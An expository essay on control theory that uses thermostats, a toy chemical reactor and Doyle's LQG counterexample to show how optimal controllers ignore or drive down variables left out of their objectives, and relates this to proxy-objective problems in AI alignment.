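# Which variables a controller can respond to, and which it trades away

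## The parts of a controller and what it means to respond to a variable

A controller is a system that chooses actions, based on its observations, to serve an objective. Examples include a household thermostat, an aircraft's autopilot, a program that learns a game from its score, and a language model trained on people's ratings. Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies such systems. An early landmark in the field is James Watt's centrifugal governor of 1788, which kept a steam engine at a roughly constant speed. Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as their designers intend, now deals with many of the same problems in a different vocabulary.

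A designer usually wants a controller to manage many variables at once, but only some of them affect what it does. A variable that matters to the designer but doesn't affect the controller's actions is a blind spot. Some blind spots are harmless because the variable stays acceptable without the controller's help. To see where the harmful ones come from, we have to examine the controller's parts.

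### The parts, in a thermostat

*Control Engineering* (2024), a set of lecture notes, describes how a thermostat controls a furnace. Someone sets a reference temperature. When the thermostat detects that the room is colder, the furnace supplies heat until the room reaches the reference, then shuts off. It starts again once the temperature has fallen somewhat below the reference. For example, the furnace might restart at 19.5 degrees if the reference is 20.

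The University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* gives the standard names for the parts of a control system. The plant is the system being controlled, here the heated room. A sensor (the thermometer) measures the plant, an actuator (the furnace) acts on it, and a control law maps sensor signals to actuator signals. An action is any output the control law can produce, which for a thermostat is on or off.

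The state of the plant is the set of variables that, together with future inputs, determine how the plant evolves. The state of a house includes the heat in its walls as well as the air temperature, because two rooms at 20 degrees cool at different speeds if one has warm brick walls and the other cold ones. An observation is a variable available to the controller when it chooses an action. The thermostat has just one, the air temperature, because its thermometer does not measure the heat in the walls. Readers from machine learning may know a different use of "state". Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* uses it for whatever information the agent has about its environment, which is closer to what control engineers mean by the observation plus some memory.

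The thermostat needs one bit of memory, which is its internal state. At 19.7 degrees, the furnace should be on if the room is warming up from 19.5 and off if it is cooling down from 20, so the thermometer reading alone does not determine the action.

The objective is the cost, reward or utility used to rank actions. A simple thermostat contains no representation of an objective. Its engineer had one in mind, which was to keep the room near 20 degrees without the furnace switching rapidly on and off, and chose a rule that serves it. Other controllers are derived by explicitly optimising an objective, but the difference is smaller than it looks. According to lecture slides from the Technion, every controller is optimal for some cost function, though not every optimal controller makes sense.

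The last part is the update rule, the procedure that changes the controller from data. An ordinary thermostat has no update rule, but one could be added that shifts the reference after the occupants have turned it down on several evenings. Sutton, Barto and Williams, in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, divide control problems into those where the system must follow a reference and those where it must maximise or minimise some function of the plant's behaviour. They class reinforcement learning, in which a system uses reward to improve its actions, as a way to adapt controllers to the second kind of problem.

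### The linear form

Most of the exact results on blind spots use a standard model in which everything except the cost is linear:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

y = Cx

J = ∫ (x'Qx + u'Ru) dt

Here x is the list of state variables, u the list of actions, y the list of observations and J the total cost, which the controller should minimize. The prime turns a column of numbers into a row, so x'Qx is a single number. The integral runs over a fixed period or, in many textbook problems, an infinite one.

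The state variables are deviations from target, so x = 0 means that every variable is at its target. A small change of variables puts a real plant in this form. The textbook chapter *Optimal Linear State Feedback Control Systems* does this for an electric motor. The motor's speed falls at a rate of 0.5 times its value per second, and each volt applied adds 150 radians per second every second. Holding the motor at 300 radians per second takes a constant 1 volt, since 0.5 × 300 = 150 × 1. If x is the speed minus 300 and u is the voltage minus 1, then dx/dt = −0.5x + 150u, so A is −0.5 and B is 150.

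With several variables each letter becomes a matrix, and each matrix answers a separate question about the design:

- A is what the plant does if left alone. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which variable j pushes variable i. A positive entry on the diagonal, with nothing to offset it, means a deviation that feeds on itself.
- B is the reach of the actuators. A row of zeros means that no action pushes that variable directly, though an action may still get to it by way of another variable.
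- C is what the sensors deliver. A column of zeros means that the variable is missing from the readings.
- Q is the price of deviations. If Q has entries only on its diagonal, x'Qx is just a weighted sum of squares, q1·x1² + q2·x2² and so on.
- R is the price of action, in the same form.

The cost includes a term for action because, according to the same chapter, minimizing a cost that counts only deviations generally leads to indefinitely large inputs. Hespanha, in *LQR/LQG Optimal Control*, describes the resulting trade-off with a single constant that multiplies the action term. If the constant is very large, the total cost is lowest when the controller acts little and tolerates large deviations, while if it is very small, the controller should use large inputs to remove them.

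A person usually chooses the numbers in Q. Hespanha distinguishes the measured output, which the available sensors determine, from the controlled output, which consists of the signals the designer chooses to make small. A common starting point is Bryson's rule, which weights each squared signal by one over the square of its largest acceptable value. If a temperature should stray by at most 2 degrees, its weight is 1/4, so a 2-degree error adds cost at a rate of 1 and a 4-degree error at a rate of 4. The designer then usually adjusts the weights by trial and error.

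The sign conditions on these matrices matter a good deal for blind spots. In lecture notes on the same problem, Chen requires R to be positive definite, so every nonzero action adds to the cost. Q need only be positive semidefinite, so no deviation can lower the cost, but some may add nothing to it. An objective can therefore meet these conditions while leaving a variable out. Designers routinely leave variables out, sometimes deliberately. In the words of the Technion slides, "no performance index can reflect all our requirements".

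### Responding, defined by intervention

In winter, the furnace runs more on days when there are icicles on the gutter, but the thermostat does not respond to the icicles. Knocking them off does not change how much the furnace runs. Cold weather causes both the icicles and the heating, but a record of the two occurring together is not enough to rule out that the icicles drive the furnace.

So the definition has to involve changing the variable, at least on paper. A controller responds to a variable if setting it to another value, with the rest of the setup held fixed, changes the controller's action. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) puts this in the notation of causal models. Here ε stands for all the background factors that the model leaves unexplained, D(ε) is the decision given those factors, and D_x(ε) is the decision given the same factors after an intervention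 that sets the variable X to x. A policy, meaning a rule from observations to decisions, responds to X if D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε) for at least one value x and one background ε.

"Hold the rest fixed" means keeping the background and the mechanisms the same, including the walls, the furnace and the control law, while letting the variables downstream of X change. Suppose a house cools at an hourly rate of 0.1 times the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, and the furnace shuts off at 20 degrees and turns on again at 19.5. The room takes about 63 minutes to cool to 19.5 if it is 15 degrees outside, but only about 12 if it is −5. After 12 minutes, the furnace is therefore burning in the colder case and idle in the warmer one, so the thermostat responds to outdoor temperature even though it has no outdoor sensor. A test that also held the indoor temperature fixed would miss this kind of response,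 which is the most useful thing the definition can detect.

Everitt and colleagues show the same feature in a less comfortable example, where a hypothetical university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the example, race influences which school a student attended, and the school influences the grade. The predictor never receives race as an input but still responds to it, because a change of race would change the school, which would change the prediction. Gender is an input, but it has no bearing on the grade, so an accurate predictor can ignore it.

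To say that a controller does not respond to a variable is to claim that no value of the variable would change its action in any circumstances the model allows. This is a stronger claim than saying that it does respond, which requires only one value, against one background, that would change the action. Seeing a thermostat stay off on two mild evenings therefore doesn't show that it does not respond to temperature.

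The definition applies to any policy a controller has, good or bad. Everitt and colleagues use it to define a narrower notion, the response incentive, which exists for a variable when every optimal policy responds to it. They also warn that the older literature on decision diagrams uses "responsiveness" for the reverse relation, whether a decision affects a variable.

### Observing, responding, affecting, valuing

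When people say that a system "takes account of" a variable, they often don't distinguish between four relations. A controller observes a variable if the variable is available to it when it chooses an action. It responds to the variable if it would have acted differently had the variable been different. It affects the variable if a different action would have changed the variable. It values the variable if its objective includes the variable, so that a change in the variable alone would change the cost. "Values" here doesn't imply that the controller wants anything.

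A thermostat has all four for indoor temperature, which is probably why they are easy to confuse. For other variables in the same house, it has only some of them. Suppose the thermostat has a radio receiver that gives it the air pressure, but its control law doesn't use it. Suppose also that the furnace dries the air enough to crack a piano's soundboard, and that the design objective was to keep the room near 20 degrees at the lowest total gas bill, which includes a fixed daily standing charge.

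| Variable | Observes | Responds | Affects | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor temperature | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Air pressure | yes | no | no | no |
| Outdoor temperature | no | yes | no | no |
| Piano soundboard | no | no | yes | no |
| Standing charge | no | no | no | yes |

Many heating systems measure outdoor temperature and run hotter water through the radiators when the air outside is colder. Some have no indoor thermometer. These are open-loop, as *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback* uses the term, because they compute the action without measuring the quantity they are supposed to control. Such a system responds to outdoor temperature, but its objective concerns only the rooms. It responds because outdoor temperature predicts indoor temperature, and it would have no reason to in a house that lost no heat through its walls, roof or windows. The fact that a controller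 responds to a variable is therefore poor evidence that its objective includes that variable.

Conversely, the standing charge is part of the cost, and a lower charge would mean a better score, but it adds the same amount whatever the furnace does, so it cannot change which action is best. Displaying it on the thermostat would not help. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) notes that an agent may value control over a variable it cannot influence, but that this value need not predict anything about its behaviour. A follow-up, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), criticises the earlier definitions for counting events that the agent could not feasibly bring about as incentives.

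The owner cares about the piano's soundboard and the furnace cracks it, but neither the sensors nor the objective includes it. Everitt and colleagues would not call this an instrumental control incentive, which requires that the decision can change the agent's utility by way of the variable. Even when every optimal policy affects a variable in a particular way, there is no such incentive if the variable has no effect on utility. The damage to the soundboard is therefore a side effect.

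In the linear model, C specifies what the controller observes, A and B together specify what it can affect, and Q specifies which deviations it penalizes. Responding is a property of the rule that turns observations into actions. That rule results from all the other choices, so no matrix specifies what the controller responds to.

### A reactor with two deviations

A small invented plant makes the point concrete. A chemical reactor has a target output rate and a target temperature. Let x1 be the deviation of the output rate from its target, x2 the deviation of the temperature, and u the setting of a single feed valve, again measured from its normal position. With time in hours,

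dx1/dt = u

dx2/dt = x2 + u

In matrix form, A has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), and B is a column of two ones. When nobody touches the valve, an error in the output rate stays constant, while an error in the temperature grows exponentially. A temperature error of 1 degree becomes 2.7 degrees after an hour, 20 after three hours and 148 after five.

The same valve also has to control both output rate and temperature. Opening it raises both, so if output is below target while the reactor is too hot, correcting one error makes the other worse.

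Suppose for now that the controller observes both deviations and uses a rule of the form u = −k1·x1 − k2·x2, with k1 and k2 constant. In the intervention test, if we hold x1 at 0 and change x2 from 0 to 3, the valve setting changes from 0 to −3·k2. If k2 is zero, the setting does not change. Nor can the temperature affect the valve indirectly through x1, as the weather did with the thermostat, because the first row of A is all zeros and so x2 does not enter the equation for x1. With k2 = 0, the valve would therefore follow the same course whatever the reactor's temperature.

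That one number determines whether the controller responds to x2, and it may be that no engineer chose it directly. An optimiser may have computed it from Q and R, a learning procedure may have reached it from data, or the sensors may have ruled out any value but zero. In a short comment, *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell raised the alignment form of the problem, which is what happens to a variable people care about when a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it can change. For the reactor, we can give exact answers to the narrower question of which part of the design (the objective, the sensors, the actuators, the internal state or the update rule) determines whether the controller responds to the temperature.

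## Variables missing from the cost: an optimal regulator that ignores a runaway

A controller can ignore a variable because its objective omits it, even when its sensors and actuators are perfect. We assume for now that the controller measures every state variable exactly. The linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, is the controller that minimises J = ∫ (x'Qx + u'Ru) dt for a linear plant. Because it has an exact solution, we can trace how a missing term in Q affects the control action.

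### Solving for the optimal regulator

The derivation completes a square. Suppose a symmetric matrix P satisfies the algebraic Riccati equation,

A'P + PA + Q − PBR⁻¹B'P = 0

and let K = R⁻¹B'P. Multiplying out confirms that, along any path of the plant,

x'Qx + u'Ru = (u + Kx)'R(u + Kx) − d(x'Px)/dt

Integrating over time gives the total cost as the starting value of x'Px, minus its long-run limit, plus an integral that is never negative. If the input sends the state to zero, that limit is zero. The controller then minimizes the cost by choosing u = −Kx, which makes the integral zero and leaves a total cost of x(0)'Px(0).

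Mirkin's *Control Theory*, the Technion slides cited earlier, proves the result this way and requires, as part of the problem, that the state go to zero. Chen's *Linear Quadratic Optimal Control* omits that requirement, remarking that the control will have to drive the state to the origin anyway because J would otherwise grow without bound. Whether J would grow without bound depends on what the cost contains.

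Suppose a plant has one variable, with dx/dt = x + u, and the cost counts only control effort, so that J = ∫ u² dt. Setting u = 0 gives J = 0, the lowest possible value, so the optimal input is zero and x grows like e^t. The Riccati equation reduces to 2P − P² = 0, with solutions P = 0 and P = 2. The first gives u = 0. The second gives u = −2x, which turns growth at rate 1 into decay at rate 1, with J = 2 from a start at x = 1. Johansson's *Linear quadratic control* describes this as the general pattern when the cost weights control effort heavily: the smallest input that stabilises a one-variable plant reverses the sign of its growth rate.

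Bertsekas (2017), in *Stable Optimal Control and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming*, works through the same problem in discrete time, where the state is multiplied by γ > 1 at each step before the input is added. The two solutions are now 0 and γ² − 1. Value iteration, which lengthens the horizon one step at a time, replaces P by γ²P/(P + 1). P stays at zero if it starts there and converges to γ² − 1 from any positive start. With γ = 2 and a start of 0.001, P is 0.06 after three steps, 0.76 after five and 2.99 after ten. The starting value is equivalent to a penalty of 0.001 on the square of whatever deviation is left at the end. That penalty has little effect over three steps, but over ten it raises P almost to its limit of 3, whereas without it P would stay at 0.

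### The reactor without a temperature term

In the reactor from the previous section, a single valve u moves both the output rate and the temperature:

dx1/dt = u

dx2/dt = x2 + u

Suppose the designer penalizes valve movement and errors in the output rate, but not temperature, so that J = ∫ (x1² + u²) dt. The reactor starts one unit below its target output and at its target temperature, so x1 = −1 and x2 = 0.

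Because dx1/dt = u, the running cost x1² + u² equals (u + x1)² − d(x1²)/dt. Any input with a finite total cost must bring x1 to zero, so its total cost is 1 + ∫ (u + x1)² dt. This is never less than 1, and it equals 1 when u = −x1.

Under this rule, the output error decays as x1 = −e^(−t) and the valve opening as u = e^(−t), while the temperature deviation grows as x2 = sinh t = (e^t − e^(−t))/2. The temperature is 1.2 degrees too high after one hour, 10 after three and 74 after five. A real reactor would leave the range of any linear model at some point during this rise, but the rise does not affect the cost, which approaches 1.

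In the rule u = −k1·x1 − k2·x2, the optimiser has set k2 to zero, so the controller does not respond to the temperature, x2. This is despite the thermometer working, its reading reaching the controller, and the valve strongly affecting the temperature.

An optimal regulator may still respond to a variable left out of the cost. Mirkin designs a regulator for two connected water tanks, with water flowing both ways between them. One version of the cost penalizes only the first tank's level and pumping. For one choice of the pumping weight, the optimal gains are 2.46 on the first tank's level and 0.48 on the second's. The regulator responds to the second level because that level will soon change the first. In the reactor, however, the temperature has no influence on the output rate, so it can neither add to the cost directly nor help predict future cost.

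### What it costs to control the temperature

Now require that both deviations go to zero and leave the cost as it was. The reactor's Riccati equation has two solutions that could represent a cost. One has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), which gives u = −x1 again. The other has the rows (3, −4) and (−4, 8), and it gives

u = x1 − 4x2

at a cost of 3. Both eigenvalues of the closed loop, meaning the growth rates of its basic motions, are −1, so every deviation dies out.

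The valve setting is u = (2t − 1)e^(−t), so the valve starts by closing even though output is already too low. The output deviation, −(1 + 2t)e^(−t), worsens from −1 to −1.21 over the first half hour before it recovers. The temperature dips by at most 0.37 degrees.

This detour is unavoidable. Solving the temperature equation gives x2(t) = e^t ∫ e^(−s) u(s) ds, integrated from 0 to t. The valve openings must add up to 1 over time for the output to reach its target, and the same openings weighted by e^(−s) must add up to 0 for the temperature to settle. Early openings carry more weight because the heat they add has longer to grow. The valve therefore has to close early and later open by more than it closed.

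The rule u = −x1 avoids the detour by letting the temperature run away. Valve movement adds 0.5 to the cost under both regulators. Output error adds 0.5 under this rule and 2.5 under the regulator that prevents the runaway, so ignoring the temperature lowers the total cost by 2.

### A tiny weight and a long horizon

An obvious repair is to put a small charge on temperature. With the running cost x1² + q·x2² + u² and any q above zero, the optimal rule and its cost from the same start are

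u = x1 − (2 + √(4 + q))·x2

J = 1 + √(4 + q)

The cost is 3.24 for q = 1 and 3.0025 for q = 0.01. It tends to 3 as q shrinks towards zero, but drops to 1 at q = 0. The jump occurs because the horizon is infinite. Under u = −x1 the squared temperature error grows like e^(2t)/4, so its total is infinite and any positive q makes the cost infinite. Bertsekas proves a general version for discrete-time plants that may be nonlinear. As an added penalty on distance from the target shrinks to zero, the optimal cost tends to the best that a stable policy can achieve, which may be well above the unconstrained optimum.

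Including a variable in the cost does not always stop it from running away over a finite horizon. Over T hours, the temperature term under the rule u = −x1 adds only q(sinh(2T)/4 − T/2) to the cost, or about 0.003 for q = 10⁻⁶ and a five-hour run. The optimal regulator for those five hours still leaves the reactor about 74 degrees too hot. The temperature term does not reach 2, the cost of stabilising, until about 8.3 hours, and making q a hundred times smaller would delay that by another 2.3 hours.

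Discounting can have the same effect, and most reinforcement learning discounts future reward. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) studies regulators whose future costs shrink by a constant factor per step. If the factor is small enough, the usual conditions on the plant and the cost no longer ensure that the optimal controller is stable. In the reactor, multiplying the running cost by e^(−3t) reduces the total temperature cost under the original rule, u = −e^0·x1, to about 0.13q. For small q, the discounted optimum then allows the runaway, because the discount shrinks future costs faster than the squared error grows.

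### When the cost guarantees a stable optimum

Two conditions are enough when the cost is undiscounted and the horizon is infinite. Q can be written as H'H, where Hx lists the deviations that add to the cost.

- The plant is stabilisable: some feedback rule brings every starting state to zero.
- The plant is detectable through the cost: every mode that fails to die out by itself shows up in Hx.

A mode is one of the plant's basic patterns of motion when no control is applied, such as the reactor's temperature growing like e^t. If both conditions hold, the optimal regulator is stable, and the Riccati equation has only one positive semidefinite solution.

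The proof is short. Stabilisability means that some input has a finite cost, so the optimal input does too. Since R charges for every action, both Hx and u then have a finite total square over time. Johansson's definition of detectability supplies the remaining step: there is a matrix L for which A − LH is stable. We can add and subtract LHx to write the plant as

dx/dt = (A − LH)x + LHx + Bu

This is a stable system driven by two signals, LHx and Bu, whose squares have finite totals over time, so its state goes to zero. The argument uses only the fact that the cost is finite, so it applies to every input with a finite cost, including the optimal one.

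When the reactor's cost has no temperature term, H is the row (1, 0). An error in temperature alone gives Hx = 0, and no choice of L removes the growth rate of 1. Any positive q adds a row (0, √q) to H and makes the system detectable. Detectability is a yes-or-no property, so the size of q did not matter over an infinite horizon.

We cannot drop the condition either. If the plant starts in a mode that neither dies out nor adds to the cost, zero input has zero cost and every other input has a positive cost, so the unique optimum leaves the mode as it is. Without stabilisability, the objective may instead fail to rank the inputs. In Chen's example, dx/dt = x + 0·u with a penalty on x, every input has infinite cost.

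*When does stabilizability imply the existence of infinite horizon optimal control* (2020) gives a local counterpart of this condition for nonlinear plants. When it holds, an optimal control exists and brings the state to zero from starting points near zero. A matching condition, with the sensor matrix C in place of H, determines whether a controller can estimate the state.

Some textbook versions of the problem use a weaker condition. Mirkin rules out only uncosted modes exactly on the border between growth and decay, and Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, list a similar technical condition. This is enough because they separately require a stable solution. The reactor meets their condition, so a software routine that returns the stabilising solution will give u = x1 − 4x2 even though the cost has no temperature term. Its user may never find out that the cost alone would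 have allowed the runaway. A procedure that uses only J has no separate stability requirement.

### Zero dynamics

The theorem relies on the penalty on control input as well as on Hx. Without that penalty, an output can stay exactly at its target while other state variables grow. The plant's zero dynamics are the motion that remains when the input holds an output at zero.

Keeping the reactor's output rate, x1, at zero forever requires u = 0, so its zero dynamics are dx2/dt = x2. The hidden variable, x2, grows without any input from the valve.

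Other outputs have zero dynamics that appear only under active control. Suppose the quality of the reactor's product depends on the balance between output rate and temperature, and the designer scores only y = 2x1 − x2. If nobody touches the valve, any lasting deviation in either variable shows up in y. But a controller that holds y at exactly zero must keep x2 = 2x1 and, since dy/dt = u − x2, set u = x2. The output rate then follows dx1/dt = 2x1. Starting from x1 = 0.01 and x2 = 0.02, the deviations reach 220 and 440 after five hours, while y stays at zero.

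In this second case, even a small penalty on valve movement prevents the runaway over an infinite horizon, because the valve setting would grow too and the total of its square would be infinite. Both modes affect the score y, so the theorem applies. Without the penalty (R = 0), the internal variables could run away while the cost stayed at its minimum. The penalty therefore limits wear on the valve, but it can also be the only term in the cost that rises with the internal variables.

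### Robustness as a missing requirement

Every cost so far assumes that the model is exact. Real valves might deliver 10 percent more or less than the controller commands, and J has no term for the effect of that error. If m is the ratio of delivered to commanded action, the gain margin is the range of m around 1 for which the closed loop stays stable. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees, that the loop tolerates.

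An LQR that measures the full state has good margins anyway. With a single input, Mirkin derives from the Riccati equation that

|1 + L(jω)|² ≥ 1 at every frequency ω

where L(jω) is the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies a sinusoidal signal. At L = −1 the feedback would exactly sustain an oscillation, and the inequality keeps L at least a distance of 1 from that point. It follows that the loop is stable for every m above 1/2 and has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees. The one-variable regulator u = −2x sits right at the limit, since dx/dt = (1 − 2m)x decays only for m above 1/2. The reactor's u = x1 − 4x2 does better and is stable for every m above 1/3.

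Engineers still depend on this guarantee. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares an LQR-based flight controller with one designed by backstepping. Both had equally large margins on the plant studied, but only the LQR design guaranteed them at every flight condition a production aircraft must cover.

The guarantee is a by-product of the mathematics, not a term in the cost, and modest changes to the problem can remove it. Bertsekas's discrete-time regulator is stable only for m between γ/(γ + 1) and γ/(γ − 1). This range is 0.67 to 2 for γ = 2, but only 0.91 to 1.11 for γ = 10. *Safe Stabilizing Linear Feedback* (2026) finds that an optimal regulator restricted to satisfy a safety constraint does not automatically have the standard margins, so it constructs a controller whose margins it certifies separately. The change that drew the most attention was adding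 an estimator.

### Doyle's counterexample

Controllers seldom measure the whole state. The usual extension of LQR, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, adds random disturbances and noisy, incomplete measurements. A Kalman filter estimates the state by running a copy of the plant model and correcting it in proportion to the gap between the measured and predicted outputs. The LQR gains then act on the estimates as if they were the true state. The filter and the gains can be designed separately, and combining them gives the lowest expected cost.

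After the LQR guarantees appeared in the mid-1970s, it was natural to ask which margins carry over to LQG. The abstract of Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, consists of the words "There are none." John Doyle, who did the work for Honeywell, gave a plant with two states (unrelated to the reactor's):

dx1/dt = x1 + x2 + w

dx2/dt = x2 + u + w

y = x1 + v

The same disturbance w, of intensity σ, pushes both states, and noise v of intensity 1 corrupts the single measurement. The running cost is q(x1 + x2)² + u². Solving one Riccati equation for the regulator and another for the filter gives

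u = −f·(estimate of x1 + estimate of x2), with f = 2 + √(4 + q)

filter gain on both estimates: d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Now let the actuator deliver m·u while the filter's model still assumes u. The two states and two estimates together have a characteristic polynomial of degree four, and the loop can be stable only if all its coefficients are positive. Two of them depend on m:

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

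1 + (1 − m)df > 0

Rearranged, these confine m to the interval

1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df)

We can make f and d as large as we like by raising q and σ, and the interval then shrinks toward 1 from both sides. *no gain margins lqg* (2017), a post that works through the algebra, takes d = f = 10,000. An actuator that is one millionth too strong then makes the loop unstable. If both states are measured and f is the same, the loop is stable for every m above 2/f, or 0.0002.

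The trouble comes from the product df. The filter predicts the effect of each action assuming that m = 1. If the actuator is slightly too strong, the prediction is slightly off. The filter treats the gap between prediction and measurement as a change in the state and multiplies it by d, and the regulator multiplies the result by f. J does not reflect this, because it is the expected cost at m = 1 only.

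Gains of 10,000 are extreme, and sensible weights might avoid the problem. The control engineer Sigurd Skogestad raised this possibility in an undated letter to Doyle, *doyle counterexample*, where he pointed out that it is unusual for a single disturbance to enter both states at once. He then computed the margins for several designs on the same plant, including a PID controller, the common industrial type that acts on the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. The LQR and LQG rows all use q = 1.

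| Design | Stable range of m | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|
| LQR, both states measured | 0.47 to ∞ | 62° |
| LQG, Doyle's disturbance, σ = 1 | 0.92 to 1.06 | 9° |
| LQG, disturbance only at the actuator, σ = 1 | 0.91 to 1.08 | 9° |
| The same, σ = 10⁶ | 0.52 to 6.05 | 51° |
| The same, σ = 10¹² | 0.47 to 167 | 61° |
| PID, standard tuning rule | 0.33 to ∞ | 46° |

With Doyle's disturbance, no choice of q and σ helps much. Both f and d are always above 4, so the upper limit on m stays below 1.0625. The full stability test gives a lower limit of about 0.92 as q and σ approach zero. Skogestad's best value of 0.875 is too low because it comes from the first inequality alone.

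The design is just as fragile with the more ordinary disturbance at σ = 1, so Doyle's unusual choice does not fully explain the fragility. With the ordinary disturbance, the margins recover as σ rises, but at σ = 10¹² the modeled disturbance no longer describes anything in the plant. The designer gives the filter a false noise level to obtain a property that the cost omits. This technique is called loop transfer recovery, and Doyle's paper had already suggested a filter that gives up some optimality.

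### The turn to robust control

Practitioners had problems with LQG controllers before the counterexample explained them. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Editorial*, recount a classified study from the mid-1970s in which an LQG controller caused a Trident submarine to surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A design study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft also gave disappointing results. Rosenbrock and McMorran (1971), in *Good, bad, or optimal?*, had already argued that quadratic-optimal control of an industrial plant is usually infeasible and can have serious defects where it is feasible. According to Safonov and Fan, Rosenbrock and McMorran also complained that the theory did not require an adequate stability margin when loop gains change.

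Within a few years, control theory's main concern moved from optimality to robustness. In the new methods, the designer specifies how far the real plant may differ from the model, and the controller must keep every plant in that range stable. In 1981, George Zames introduced H∞ control, which limits the worst amplification of a disturbance over all frequencies, whereas LQG minimises an average. Around the same time, studies at MIT found that the standard adaptive controllers of the day, which adjust themselves from data, had vanishingly small robustness too.

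LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, keeps its mirrors aligned with many feedback loops, which engineers have tuned by hand. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) computed LQG controllers for an example alignment system under a range of cost weights. Every controller that beat the hand-tuned one on both performance measures had a poor phase margin, and the margins shrank as the weights emphasized one of those measures, the detector's range, more. Adding an H∞ bound to the LQG problem produced controllers that were both quiet and robust. The hand-tuned controller scored worse on the stated objectives partly because its designers had also met a robustness requirement that those objectives left out.

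Some plants remain hard to control even when the requirement is stated. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) note in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* that some plants lack robustness under any controller, including certain plants with unstable zero dynamics. They also prove a lower bound on how much worse than the optimum a controller learned from recorded data must perform. The bound applies to any learning algorithm that produces a stabilising linear controller. For fragile examples, including one modelled on Doyle's, it implies that learning takes a great deal of data.

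Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each LQG design individually. Skogestad observes that LQG now appears almost everywhere inside model predictive control, which repeatedly re-optimises a plan over a short horizon, yet he finds little mention of the small margins Doyle pointed out. He adds that most stability proofs for model predictive control assume perfect measurement of every state.

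Since no cost can express every requirement, Mirkin tells students to treat optimisation as a design tool, not as the goal of control. He would judge an optimisation method by how simple its solutions are, how easily the weights tune them, and which useful properties come as by-products. By that standard LQR does very well, mostly because it provides stability margins that are not part of the cost. Among the drawbacks of LQG, Johansson lists that the link between the weights and properties such as robustness is often hard to see, so designers choose the weights by trial and error. The final numbers in Q therefore partly reflect that adjustment and are not a reliable measure of how much the designer cares about each variable.

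## When an omitted variable is ignored and when it is driven down

In his 2014 comment, Stuart Russell wrote that a system optimising a function of n variables, with an objective that depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The results may be bad if people care about any of those variables.

The reactor's runaway temperature fits this description, though mainly because temperature errors in that plant grow on their own. Russell's claim also covers plants with no instability, where it isn't always true. For example, if the objective is −(x − 3)² and y is a second variable that can lie anywhere between 0 and 10 and has no connection with x, every value of y is optimal. A solver that climbs the gradient will leave y where it started, because the gradient in that direction is zero. Omitting y from the objective is therefore not enough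 to make the solver change it.

### What an omitted variable costs the optimiser

Suppose a controller chooses the levels of several variables s1, s2 and so on to maximise a proxy û, the stated objective that stands in for a fuller true utility. Limited resources impose a constraint c(s) ≤ 0. At an optimum, the standard Lagrange condition holds for every variable that is not at one of its bounds:

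∂û/∂s_i = λ · ∂c/∂s_i

Here λ is how much the proxy would increase with slightly more resources, and we assume it is positive. If the proxy omits a variable s_k, the left side is zero, so the condition can hold only where ∂c/∂s_k is also zero.

How the optimiser sets s_k therefore depends on how s_k enters the constraint. If s_k uses no resources, any value will do, as with y above. If increasing it always uses up resources, no interior value satisfies the condition, and the optimiser sets s_k to its lower bound. If increasing it frees up resources, the optimiser raises it.

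An omitted variable can raise the proxy at some levels and lower it at others. Suppose a factory's output x can be at most 10 − (y − 2)², where y is the hours of rest its workers get in a shift. The proxy is output alone, and the true utility is x + y. If the workers start with no rest, output and true utility are both 6. Maximising output sets rest at 2 hours and raises true utility to 12, close to the maximum of 12.25, which requires 2.5 hours of rest. Similarly, a thermostat keeps water pipes from freezing even though its objective doesn't include them.

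### Competition for a shared resource

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a model in which increasing any attribute of the world uses up resources. The state of the world is a list of L attributes, all of which the designer cares about, and each attribute i has a lower bound b_i. True utility U and the constraint function C are both continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. A state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0 and no attribute is below its bound. The proxy is a continuous, strictly increasing function of fewer than L attributes.

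The controller moves the state along a continuous path of feasible states, along which the proxy approaches its highest feasible value. The model doesn't specify an algorithm or a speed, so its results apply to any optimiser that eventually succeeds.

The basic theorem is that if such a path converges to a point, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. To prove this, suppose the path converges to a state where some omitted attribute is above its bound. We can lower that attribute slightly without changing the proxy, which does not depend on it. This reduces C and frees some of the resource. Since C is continuous, we can then raise one of the proxy's attributes slightly and still have a feasible state. The proxy is now higher than at the supposed end point, so the path was not approaching the proxy's highest value.

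This proof depends almost entirely on the assumption that C rises with every attribute. The assumption is reasonable when the attributes simply compete for a budget, floor space or hours in the day. It fails for rest in the factory, where the first cuts below 2 hours would reduce output and so free nothing to reallocate.

The theorem also doesn't show that driving the omitted attribute to its bound is harmful. The designer might have wanted it there too, if the resources do more good elsewhere. We have to look at true utility to know whether the exchange is bad.

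### Two features and one constraint

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), gives an example small enough to work through by hand. There are two features, x and y, both at least 0. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x, and the constraint is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best feasible state splits the resource evenly, with 2^x and 2^y both equal to 10. Then x and y are each about 3.32, and true utility is about 6.64. The proxy is highest when y is 0, where 2^x is 19 and x is about 4.25. True utility there is also about 4.25.

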